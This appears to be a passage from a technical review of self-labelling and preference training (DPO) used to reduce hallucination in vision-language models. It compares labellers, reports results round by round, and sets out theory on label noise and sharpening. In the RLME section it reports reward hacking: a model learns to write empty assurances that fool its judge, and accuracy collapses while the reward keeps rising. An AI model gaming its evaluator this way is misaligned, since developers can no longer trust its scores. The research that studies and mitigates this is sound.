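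OPA-DPO also shows that a stronger model's corrections can compete with labels on a model's own answers. In the same team's tests, the 7B model hallucinated less after OPA-DPO than after RLAIF-V on AMBER (11.6% against 16.2%) and Object HalBench (13.0% against 16.0%), and OPA-DPO used less than a third as much data. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench (38% against 45%) and described slightly more of each image. OPA-DPO took its requests and reference answers from RLAIF-V's data, so the methods aren't fully separate. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading images, Nam and Jeong report that LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.1% with RLAIF-V and rose to 47.9% with OPA-DPO.

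### Training on a stronger model's descriptions

Chen and colleagues, who developed OSCAR, argue that a strong teacher can make a weaker model hallucinate more. They had Qwen3-VL 8B write detailed descriptions of images from LLaVA's instruction data, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 of them. Qwen3-VL scored an F1 of 88.91% on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.87% before fine-tuning. Its score was lower after all four runs, and it dropped further with more data. On AMBER, the shares of invented objects and of typically imagined objects both increased.

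They attribute this to the teacher describing things the student can't make out. In one example, the teacher, Qwen3-VL, mentions a computer mouse, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp in the background. The student, a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, omits these objects and invents a mirror, a poster and a blue wall. It has learned that a good description contains many small details, and it supplies them from its language prior.

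This experiment provides little evidence about labels from a stronger model, because it didn't use any. Supervised fine-tuning makes every word of the teacher's text more probable, including words for objects the student can't detect, such as a floor lamp. A teacher that only labels chooses between two descriptions the student wrote, so the student never has to imitate the teacher's mentions of those objects.

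A similar concern could still apply to labels. A teacher might reject an answer for an error the student can't detect, and the label alone wouldn't identify the error. If this were a serious problem, a more capable labeller should sometimes train a small model worse. The evidence so far points the other way, since LLaVA-NeXT 34B's labels worked better than OmniLMM 12B's, and Nam and Jeong got very low error scores with a 72B judge.

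Outside text can also reduce hallucination. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning stage used such text and lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 34.7% to 23.2%, but much of the text was the model's own writing with small corrections by GPT-4V. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that outside text is more useful when it stays close to what the model would write.

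### Separating the writer from the judge

Much of the advantage that papers credit to self-feedback may therefore come from training on the model's own (on-policy) answers. For example, in *HII-DPO* (2026), the model in training writes both answers, but GroundingDINO, a separate object detector, rejects an answer if it can't find an object the answer mentions. In the methods of Yu, Xu and colleagues and of Nam and Jeong, the model in training also writes the answers, and something other than that model judges them.

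A direct test of self-labelling would have the model and a stronger model label the same answers, then train a copy of the model on each set of labels. None of the experiments above does this. Nam and Jeong's experiment with different judges has the right design, but all three judges were far more capable than LLaVA-1.5. The judges' high agreement shows that the task is easy for strong models, but it might not be for a 7B model.

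Indirect evidence conflicts. Yu and colleagues' labeller comparison suggests that accuracy matters, so a 7B model's own labels should train it less well than a 34B model's. Yet Han and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 4.7% with its own verdicts, while RLAIF-V reached 10.5% with the 34B labeller. Han and colleagues used about 68,000 requests, compared with RLAIF-V's 16,000, and asked about objects in a form close to what the benchmark counts. Either factor may explain the gap, but the result shows that a weak labeller can be good enough when there is plenty of data and the questions are simple.

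Outside labels, like self-labels, may help newer models less. Han and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained much less from its own verdicts than LLaVA-1.5 did, perhaps because it confirms its remaining errors when asked. With the 72B judge, Nam and Jeong lowered LLaVA-1.5's average error score by 85%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's by only 14%, from 9.48 to 8.16, and InternVL3.5 8B's by 22%. A weak self-judge can't explain these smaller reductions, although the 72B judge belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-VL 7B and may miss some of the same errors.

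## Repeated rounds: what happens when the model keeps labelling its own answers

After a model trains on its preference pairs, its answers and mistakes change. RLAIF-V, CSR and OSCAR therefore repeat the whole procedure, from sampling answers to training, for several rounds. In these multimodal experiments, most of the improvement usually comes in the first round. In a text-only experiment that ran for much longer, accuracy eventually fell sharply.

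### The loop

Call the starting model $M_0$. Round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The developers choose a set of requests, each with an image.
2. The current model, $M_{t-1}$, writes several answers to each request.
3. A labeller scores the answers, and the scores determine the preference pairs.
4. DPO trains $M_{t-1}$ on these pairs, relative to a reference model. The result is $M_t$.

The methods differ in whether the labeller changes between rounds and whether the requests are new.

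| Method | Labeller | Reference model | Requests | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | The same early copy of OmniLMM every time | The model at the start of the round | 4,000 new ones per round | 4 |
| CSR | The current model's sentence probabilities, with a fixed CLIP model | The model at the start of the round | The same 13,000 or so every time | 3, with results for up to 5 |
| OSCAR | The current model, with fixed human lists of objects | The model at the start of the round | Drawn from LLaVA's instruction data | 3 |

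A frozen labeller, as in RLAIF-V, can neither deteriorate nor improve during training. In OSCAR, any change in the model's judgement carries over into the next round's labels. CSR lies between the two because its sentence probabilities change during training but its CLIP score doesn't.

Moving the reference model matters more than it may seem to. DPO's penalty for drift applies only to the distance from the reference, so when the reference moves, each round starts with a drift of zero. Suppose the labeller's reward $r$ stays the same and every round reaches the best solution of its objective. After $T$ rounds, the model is

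$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{T}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

which is what a single round with $\beta/T$ would give. Now suppose the labeller wrongly gives the sentence about a kitchen clock a reward 0.05 higher than the sentence about a bare wall. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round multiplies the odds in favour of the clock by 1.65, and five rounds multiply them by about 12. With the original model as a permanent reference, the factor would stay at 1.65 however often the developers repeated the training. Real training stops well short of the best solution, so these factors are too large, but a small, constant bias in the labels does accumulate in this way.

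### Why fixed pairs go stale

Suppose training on the kitchen pair has mostly stopped the model from mentioning a clock, but it now sometimes describes a round mirror on the same bare wall. More training on that pair still lowers the probability of the clock sentence, which the model now rarely writes, but the pair contains no information about the mirror. To penalise mentions of the mirror, someone has to sample new answers and label them.

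Yu and colleagues compared repeated rounds of feedback with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs, using the 12B version of RLAIF-V. Ordinary DPO soon stopped improving the model. With repeated rounds, hallucination on Object HalBench continued to fall and the overall win rate on RefoMB continued to rise. The labeller stayed the same, so a better judge can't explain the advantage. But each round used new requests as well as new answers, and the new requests may account for part of it.

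CSR reuses its requests in later rounds, and its scores also improved after the first round. New answers to old requests therefore seem to help, although further training on the first round's pairs might have produced part of the gain.

### Results round by round

Zhou and colleagues describe CSR as a three-round method, but they also report results for five rounds on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and three rounds on Vila 7B, another open multimodal model. The CSR columns below give the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR$_s$) for 500 COCO photographs. The OSCAR columns give the corresponding rate that Chen and colleagues report on Object HalBench.

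| After round | CSR, LLaVA-1.5 7B | CSR, LLaVA-1.5 13B | CSR, Vila 7B | OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5 7B | OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 48.8% | 48.3% | 31.0% | 49.0% | 44.8% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 36.0% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 36.0% | 28.2% | 28.6% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 27.6% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 27.4% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 18.3% | 28.0% | – | – | – |

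Five rounds of CSR cut the share of captions containing an invented object by 30 percentage points for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, and 22 of those points came in the first round. Later gains would be smaller in any case because fewer errors remained, but each later round also removed a smaller proportion of them. The first round cut the number of faulty captions by 45%, and the next four cut the number still left by 14%, 9%, 10% and 4%. If every round had achieved a 45% cut, only about 2% of captions would have contained an invented object after five rounds. The errors that survived the first round were evidently harder for CSR to remove.

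The 13B model's progress was less regular. Its rate didn't change in the second round, fell by eight points in the third and then levelled off. With 500 captions, each rate has a standard error of about two points, so the eight-point fall is probably real, but the changes in rounds four and five could be noise.

The 7B model's average over all of CSR's benchmarks, including those for general ability, rose from 66.61 before training to 71.02 after one round, and then to 71.74, 72.09, 72.24 and 72.39 over the next four. Averaging the 13B results in the same way gives 68.08 before training and 71.00, 70.97, 71.95, 71.78 and 71.73 after the five rounds, so the larger model scored highest after the third. Zhou and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model is converging.

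In one of the paper's examples, a photograph taken at a zoo, the untrained 13B model described two girls and their mother on a street with benches, umbrellas, a clock and a handbag, and didn't mention the large animal next to them. After one round it described a family feeding a furry brown animal, "possibly a yak", with a man holding a baby. After three rounds it described a woman holding her child beside a yak or a bison. This last description no longer mentioned the clock or the umbrellas, but it ended by calling the scene a memorable and educational experience, which can't be checked against the photograph.

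Hallucination rates fall in every round of OSCAR, but some other scores get worse along the way, although Chen and colleagues write that it improves in every round on every measure. The 13B model scored 37.6 on MM-Vet before training and 37.4, 35.6 and 36.5 after the three rounds. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 67.9% to 71.9%, fell to 70.3% and rose again to 72.4%. Chen and colleagues also describe a "virtuous cycle" in which a better model produces better training data. One would expect such a cycle to sustain the gains, but they shrank. For the 7B model, the three rounds removed 35%, 11% and 3% of the faulty descriptions on Object HalBench.

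OSCAR made descriptions less complete mainly in the first round, and later rounds reduced invented objects further with little additional loss of real ones. The 7B model's descriptions covered 49.6% of the visible objects in AMBER's images before training, 46.0% after one round, and 45.4% and 45.7% after the next two. Combined with the CHAIR scores, these figures imply that the first round removed 3.6 real objects per 100 visible and about 1.4 invented ones, while the next two rounds together removed 0.3 real objects and 0.6 invented ones. For the 13B model, coverage fell from 50.9% to 45.8% in the first round and then recovered to 47.6%, while the number of invented objects continued to fall.

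Another experiment from the same paper indicates that the improvement comes from selecting among the model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5 7B on 10,000 of its own unselected descriptions barely changed the share of AMBER descriptions containing hallucinations, from 31.2% to 30.6%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 answers that OSCAR had marked as chosen lowered it to 15.4%, slightly below the 17.2% reached after three rounds of DPO. OSCAR's selection relies partly on human object lists.

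### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Shrinking gains may be partly due to how DPO treats pairs of different difficulty. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DA-DPO*, using a fixed set of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images or from errors inserted by a language model. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 90% of the pairs and sorted the rest into four groups by difficulty. A pair counted as easy if the chosen answer scored much higher than the rejected one, either on CLIP's measure of how well an answer matches the image or on a multimodal model's probabilities.

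Throughout training, the implicit rewards for the hardest group of pairs stayed below those for the easiest. DPO kept improving on pairs already clear and learned less from those that required attention to detail. Qiu and colleagues call this overfitting to easy pairs and blame it for the loss of general ability that often follows multimodal DPO.

Their remedy gives every pair its own factor,

$$\hat\beta = 1 + w\,\hat c + (1-w)\,\hat m$$

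where $\hat c$ and $\hat m$ lie between 0 and 1 and indicate how large the pair's CLIP gap and probability gap are relative to the rest of the data. The weight $w$ depends on how often each scorer prefers the chosen answer. The factor multiplies the implied rewards in the DPO loss. With the base setting of $\beta = 0.2$, the effective $\beta$ is close to 0.2 for the hardest pairs and close to 0.4 for the easiest.

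A higher $\beta$ lets the loss level off sooner. Under DPO, an easy pair reaches a 90% preference probability once the log ratios of its two answers differ by 5.5, whereas a hard pair needs a difference of 11. Because $\beta$ also scales the gradient, the easy pair gets a larger update at first and a smaller one only after the difference passes about 4.4. The method therefore limits the effect of easy pairs late in training, when they would otherwise keep changing the model for little benefit. In the experiments, the reward gap between the easiest and hardest groups was smaller than with plain DPO.

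This was a single pass over pairs that other methods had produced, so it doesn't test repeated self-labelling. It does suggest that the loop has an advantage, because a model that samples new answers in each round stops producing the errors it has unlearned, which automatically removes the easiest pairs from the data.

### Whether the later pairs are harder or just noisier

In a study of 500 examples from CSR, Zhou and colleagues found that both chosen and rejected answers matched the image better over the rounds, and that their average scores moved closer together. They argue that this makes the two answers harder to tell apart, which strengthens the learning.

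The gap between the average rewards of chosen and rejected answers narrowed only once. In the pairs from the untrained model, chosen answers scored 0.489 and rejected ones 0.455, a gap of 0.033. The gap was 0.025 in the second round and 0.026, 0.026 and 0.027 in the next three. The gains kept shrinking in those later rounds while the gap barely changed, so the size of the gap doesn't explain why the gains shrank.

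A small gap can also mean that more of the labels are wrong. Suppose again that the checker rejects 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and that every description contains ten claims. Early in training, it might compare a description with one false claim to one with three, and 76% of its untied labels would be correct. Later, it might compare a description with no false claims to one with a single false claim, and about 70% of its untied labels would be correct. When both descriptions are entirely true, the checker still picks a winner in 54% of comparisons, and none of those labels reflects a difference in truth. Such pairs make up a growing share of the data as the model improves.

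Consistently wrong labels may do more harm than random ones. If the checker tends to reject a true statement, such as "the wall is bare", every round of DPO will train the model to leave it out.

The rewards can't show which account is right, because they come from the labeller whose accuracy is in doubt. Shrinking gains count somewhat against the idea that harder pairs teach more, but they would also occur if the model had already learned most of what it could from the images and requests. Having people check a sample of labels from each round would answer the question directly, but the human checks of RLAIF-V's labels give one figure per labeller and don't separate the rounds.

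The source of the labels affects how a developer should treat hard pairs. DA-DPO lets hard pairs influence the model for longer, and its hardest pairs include those in which CLIP and the multimodal model both score the rejected answer higher. These pairs are the most instructive when people have verified the labels, but they may be the most likely to be wrong when the model supplied the labels itself.

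### Errors that the labeller endorses

The main risk of repeating the loop is that it removes only the errors the labeller detects. When LLaVA-1.5 7B checked 143 objects it had invented, it rejected about 55 and confirmed the other 88. If its verdicts never changed and each round halved the number of errors it detects, the total would fall from 143 to about 116, 102, 95 and 91 over four rounds. A chart of these totals would show steady convergence, but towards the 88 confirmed errors rather than zero. Further rounds could even add to those errors, since the labeller ranks an answer with a confirmed error above one with a rejected error.

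This calculation sets the limit on improvement too low. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, one round of training on LLaVA-1.5's own verdicts cut the share of invented objects on AMBER by 74%, much more than the 39% of errors the model recognised in the COCO test. Training probably generalises, so a model that learns to leave out one kind of doubtful object may also leave out others that it would have confirmed if asked.

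Still, the quality of the labeller limits what training achieves. An early version of the RLAIF-V paper includes a direct comparison of self-labels with outside labels, in which LLaVA-1.5 7B and two larger models label for the training of LLaVA-1.5 7B. Yu and colleagues tested each labeller with claim checking and with a single grade for the whole answer:

| Labeller | Procedure | Object HalBench | AMBER accuracy |
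|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model itself | Claim by claim | 39.5% | 77.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Claim by claim | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Claim by claim | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model itself | One grade per answer | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | One grade per answer | 46.7% | 57.5% |

When the 7B model labelled its own answers by checking their claims, it improved on both tests, though its labels removed less than half as much hallucination as the 34B model's labels did. When it graded whole answers instead, its hallucination on Object HalBench fell by five points, but its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions dropped by 19. The exact values are uncertain, because a later version of the paper changed the Object HalBench rate for whole-answer grading by the 34B labeller from 58.4% to 53.1%.

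When the labeller changes along with the model, the errors it marks as preferred can also change, for better or worse. The shift towards answering "no" in Han and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 was a change for the worse.

### A collapse in a text-only model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) run self-labelling for much longer. Their method, RLME, uses only text. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. The same model then receives the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". Training makes a solution more probable if its reward is above the average for that problem, and less probable if below.

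At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, averaged over six runs. Whether the judge was the current model or a frozen copy of the original made little difference. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

The solutions from this stage had become formulaic. Some kept repeating the final answer, and others contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that a judge would accept even without a correct calculation. Freezing the judge did not reliably prevent the decline in accuracy, which also occurred after an initial peak when two other models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, served as frozen judges.

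RLME is more likely to collapse than the multimodal methods because it draws new answers and updates the model continuously, whereas CSR and OSCAR do so in three to five large rounds. Its loss also has no penalty for distance from the starting model. DPO has such a penalty, but it weakens each round as the reference model is updated. Checking individual claims should also be harder to exploit than asking about the whole solution, because another model first reduces the answer to bare claims, so an assurance such as "clearly visible" has no effect.

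The multimodal runs are too short to show whether these differences are enough. In the longest, CSR's, the 13B model's average fell from 71.95 to 71.73 between the third and fifth rounds, a drop too small to count as the start of a collapse.

### Ways to keep the loop on course

The simplest precaution is to stop early. According to Rentschler and Roberts, stopping when accuracy on a validation set peaks avoids the collapse, though the judge remains just as exploitable. The training reward can't indicate when to stop, because in their work it was still rising as accuracy fell. Early stopping therefore needs some problems or images with known answers, even if the training uses none.

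Rentschler and Roberts tried adding judges, averaging the rewards from the model in training and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the judges accepted. Multimodal models that share a language prior may similarly agree that a kitchen has a clock when it doesn't.

*CREAM* (2024), a method for text models whose name stands for consistency-regularised self-rewarding, compares the current labeller with the one from the previous round. If both rank the answers in the same order, training proceeds much as usual. If they disagree, the labels count for less. Write $C$ for the share of answer pairs that the two labellers order in the same way. The loss is then a mixture of the ordinary DPO loss and the loss with the labels swapped:

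$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

Suppose the previous labeller ranked three kitchen descriptions B, A, C and the current one ranks them B, C, A. They agree on two of the three pairs, so the agreement rate $C$ is 2/3. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a 67% probability of winning, and training stops pushing the two answers apart beyond that point. This limits the damage from labels that are close to random, whereas DA-DPO does the opposite with hard pairs. It doesn't protect against an error that both labellers share, since two successive copies of a model may agree perfectly about the imaginary clock. The comparison is useless with a frozen labeller, which always ranks the same answers the same way.

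Supplying known answers was the most effective remedy in the RLME experiments. For a fraction of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct numerical answer into the judge's prompt before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable in long runs when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness.

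The logarithm in the reward may also contribute, because it can make rare checks outweigh frequent small rewards. As an invented example, suppose a trick phrase raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. On a problem with a known answer, the same judge might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, making its reward 9.1 lower than that of a right one. If the trick always comes with a wrong solution, its gains and losses roughly cancel when 1% of the answers are known, and the losses are much larger than the gains when 10% are.

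OSCAR's gate is a multimodal version of this idea, applied to every image. Its human-made object lists stay the same even when the model's judgement changes. The gate may help explain why the 13B model still removed 52% of its remaining faulty descriptions in the second round and 31% in the third. However, the 7B model had the same gate and improved much less.

If the RLME result carries over, a developer would need object lists for only a small part of the training images. However, a judge can check an arithmetic answer against the one correct number, whereas it can use an object list to check only some of the claims in a description, so a model could continue to drift on the rest.

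## Theory: when a model can learn from its own labels

When a model rejects the clock in a description of a kitchen, this self-label can't add any information about the kitchen that wasn't already in the model or the photograph. Yet LLaVA-1.5 7B mentioned far fewer nonexistent objects after training on its own labels. Theoretical work, most of it on text-only models, offers two compatible explanations. A model's labels may contain information that it doesn't use when it writes, and training can teach it to use that information. Training can also make a model more likely to produce answers that it already rates highly but seldom gives. Both explanations depend on conditions, and when these fail, the same training can make a model more certain of its mistakes.

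### A definition of the generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the first explanation a precise form. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of an answer, for example 1 for a description without errors and 0 for any other. The average quality of a model $f$ is

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(x,y)\big]$$

A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight of 0 or more. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new distribution $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in average quality:

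$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

This definition doesn't require a model to be more accurate when it checks than when it writes. For a single request, a little algebra turns it into

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the mean are over the model's own answers. The gap is positive whenever better answers tend to get larger weights.

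Suppose half of a model's descriptions of a photograph are free of errors. The model then checks them and accepts 95% of the correct descriptions and 60% of the faulty ones. Keeping only the accepted descriptions raises the correct share from 50% to $0.475/0.775$, or 61%, a gap of 11 points, even though the model misses most of the faulty descriptions. If it accepted everything, the weights would be constant and the gap would be 0. If it favored descriptions that mention a clock that isn't in the photograph, the gap would be negative.

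Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each request by the distance between the model's current average quality on that request and the maximum. In the example it is $0.11/0.50$, or about 23%. The relative gap makes strong and weak models easier to compare, because a model that is 99% accurate can't have an absolute gap of more than one percentage point.

Self-improvement then needs three things. The answers must vary in quality, since a model that always gives the same answer has nothing to select from. The verdicts must favour the better ones. And the trained model $f_{t+1}$ must come close to the reweighted distribution. If its average quality differs from that distribution's by at most $\varepsilon$, then

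$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t, g) - \varepsilon$$

The framework covers both common kinds of training. Fine-tuning on accepted answers gives those answers a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The weight $w(s) = \exp(s/\beta)$ gives the optimal solution of the objective behind DPO when the verifier's score is the reward.

A model can also improve by more than its gap, but the excess needs a separate explanation. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, two models gained more from the first round than the gap explained, because they had learned to put answers in the format the test required. Changes in length can inflate scores in a similar way. A model that describes images could lower its hallucination rate by more than its verdicts alone would explain, simply by mentioning fewer doubtful objects.

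### Where the gap appears in text models

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of text-only models that had not been instruction-tuned. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. A later table in the paper doesn't fit this result well, because it lists positive gaps for the smallest Qwen-2 model with all three methods it compares. Some medium-sized models had no positive gap when the score was the probability of the word "Correct", but did have one when they reasoned before giving a verdict. RLAIF-V also reads its verdicts from the probability of a single word, but it asks about one claim at a time, which is easier than judging a solution.

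On trivia questions, by contrast, self-checking helped little. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of 3,610 questions correctly, and selecting answers by its own verdicts added at most 0.3 points. For the 7B version, the figures were 29.1% and 0.8 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking its answer adds little information.

A model can fail to improve on a task even when answers are easy to check in principle. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles and gained 17 points from selection, while the 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing.

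Describing a photograph resembles both tasks. When the model checks its description, it still has the image as evidence, which it lacks for a trivia question. If the clock came from the language prior, a direct question gives the model a second chance to use the image. But if the image encoder never represented that part of the wall properly, checking should help as little as it does with trivia. Self-labels should therefore correct errors from the language prior better than errors of perception. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 rejected some of the objects it had invented and confirmed others, but their test doesn't separate the two causes. It also doesn't directly measure the gap, because it involved deleting objects from descriptions rather than choosing among descriptions.

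### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) develops the second explanation. It uses "sharpening" for any process that tilts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward, meaning a score of the model's own certainty. With $r_{\text{self}}$ for that score, a simple way to tilt the distribution is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r_{\text{self}}(x,y)\Big)$$

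One possible self-reward is the log-probability of the whole answer. With $\beta = 1$, the formula then squares every answer's probability before rescaling.

Suppose a model starts its sentence about the kitchen wall with "On the wall hangs a" 60% of the time, and then chooses a clock, a picture or a calendar with equal probability. The other 40% of the time it starts with "The wall", and nine times out of ten it continues with "is bare".

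| Complete sentence | Probability before | Probability after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| On the wall hangs a clock | 20% | 16% |
| On the wall hangs a picture | 20% | 16% |
| On the wall hangs a calendar | 20% | 16% |
| The wall is bare | 36% | 52% |
| Anything else | 4% | 1% |

The model invents an object in 60% of its sentences, but its most probable complete sentence is true. Greedy decoding would miss that sentence because it chooses the more probable opening before it reaches the uncertain word. Sharpening makes the true sentence more probable without any new information about the wall.

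The paper describes such cases as hidden knowledge. The model's self-reward tracks quality, but answers with a high self-reward are hard to find because there are so many possible answers. Training on selected samples does this search in advance, so the model can later give such an answer on the first attempt. When the self-reward is the probability the model gives an answer, fine-tuning on selected answers is provably optimal under certain coverage conditions, according to Song and colleagues' summary of the result. These conditions generally require the starting model to produce good answers often enough for sampling to find them.

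*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a related bound. It trains text models to prefer solutions whose intermediate steps point consistently to their final answer. Suppose the reward ranks a good answer highest and seldom favours a wrong one, and the penalty for drift is small. The training time needed for a given improvement then grows at most in proportion to $1/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the good answer's initial probability. This upper limit is ten times as high for an answer that starts at 1% as for one that starts at 10%. Yang and colleagues' argument for on-policy answers relies on much the same dependence on initial probability.

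Sharpening helps only if the outputs a model is more certain of are also more likely to be true. *RLSF-V* and the sentence probabilities in CSR depend on the same condition. The language prior can violate it by making a false sentence the most probable one.

### Random and systematic label errors under DPO

The DPO loss shows what happens to a pair when some of its labels are wrong. Take a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, and write the margin between them as $m = \beta\,[\rho_\theta(a) - \rho_\theta(b)]$. Suppose a labeller prefers $a$ with probability $p$, making a fresh random choice each time the pair comes up. The average loss and its slope are

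$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

The slope is 0 when $\sigma(m) = p$, so the best-fitting margin is

$$m^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of correct labels | Best-fitting margin | Difference in log ratios at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |

Random errors shrink the margin but don't reverse it as long as more than half of the labels are right. Even the smaller margin, a difference of 7.1 in log ratios, would multiply the odds in favour of $a$ by about 1,200 if training reached it. In practice, training usually stops well before that point.

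In RLAIF-V, however, the labeller always gives the same verdict on the same question. If that verdict is wrong, $p$ is 0 for the pair and the slope is $\sigma(m)$, which is positive for every $m$. Each training step therefore lowers the margin, and the loss has no minimum. The slope shrinks as the model fits the wrong label more closely, but it never reaches zero.

DPO also gives a mislabelled pair the most weight when the model already favours the correct response. If other training has raised the margin to 2 in favour of the bare wall, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a mislabelled one has a weight of 0.88.

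Pairs share parameters, which limits the damage. A model that learns from one kitchen pair also changes its answers about other kitchens, so labels on similar pairs partly average out. The result then depends on the share of correct labels, $p$, within each group of pairs that the model treats alike. If 100 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label and the errors are spread evenly, every group has a $p$ of 0.9 and settles at a margin of 2.2 in the right direction. If all 100 errors concern imaginary clocks in kitchens, $p$ is 0 for the clocks and 1 for everything else. Overall label accuracy is 90% in both cases, but only the second set of labels would teach the model to invent clocks.

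Self-labels probably lie between these extremes. Mistakes caused by the language prior recur in similar scenes, so they are the least likely to average out.

### Why majority voting can end in certainty about a wrong answer

In some self-rewarding methods for text, the model answers a question $n$ times and training rewards the most common answer, without the model judging any of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this drives the probability of the model's initially most probable answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

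Suppose the wrong answer to a question starts at 45%, the right one at 40% and a third one at 15%. The wrong answer wins the vote and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. In the model that the proof uses, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable score, and a training step changes that score in proportion to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.45. The wrong answer's score rises by $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.25$ and the right answer's falls by $0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.18$. With a step size of 1, the probabilities develop as follows:

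| After step | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| 2 | 64% | 24% | 11% |
| 3 | 72% | 19% | 9% |

The printed proof shows only that the leading probability keeps rising, which doesn't rule out levelling off below 1. That can't happen in this simple model, because the update that raises the probability becomes zero only when the probability reaches 1.

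The proof also assumes that the most probable answer wins every vote. With 16 samples per question, as Zhang and colleagues use in training, the wrong answer in this example would win about 53% of the first votes and the right answer 36%, with the rest tied. The right answer could therefore take the lead by chance in early votes. When two answers start close together, the proposition describes only the more likely outcome, and it becomes nearly exact only with thousands of samples.

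A second assumption is that the penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best solution multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 69% with $\beta = 1$ and at 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$.

A model's average score can rise even when its answers collapse on individual questions, because the same process causes the gain on some questions and the collapse on others. Suppose the right answer starts out as the most probable one for 60 questions in 100. If training makes the model certain of its initially most probable answer to every question, its accuracy will be 60%, which may be well above the accuracy of single samples at the start. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 3B trained with TTRL, a method that rewards the majority answer, scored 67.8% on a set of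 mathematics problems, compared with 63.6% for the untrained model with a simple prompt.

Real models can also fail in a way that is impossible when each answer has its own separate score. Because they share parameters across problems, they can learn one response that wins every vote. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its samples agree, so it receives the maximum reward even though its accuracy is close to zero. Rentschler and Roberts observed a collapse that resembles this case more than the one in the proposition, although they used a judge instead of a vote.

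### What CSR's theorem proves

The only one of these results that concerns images is a theorem from Zhou and colleagues about CSR, which combines the model's own probabilities with a CLIP score. They replace the language model with a much simpler system in which images, requests and answers are all vectors:

- The image $x_v$ and the request $x_t$ each consist of a hidden signal, transformed linearly, plus noise.
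- The true answer is $V_1^* x_v + V_2^* x_t$ plus noise, so it depends linearly on both.
- The model's answers follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around $V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t$.
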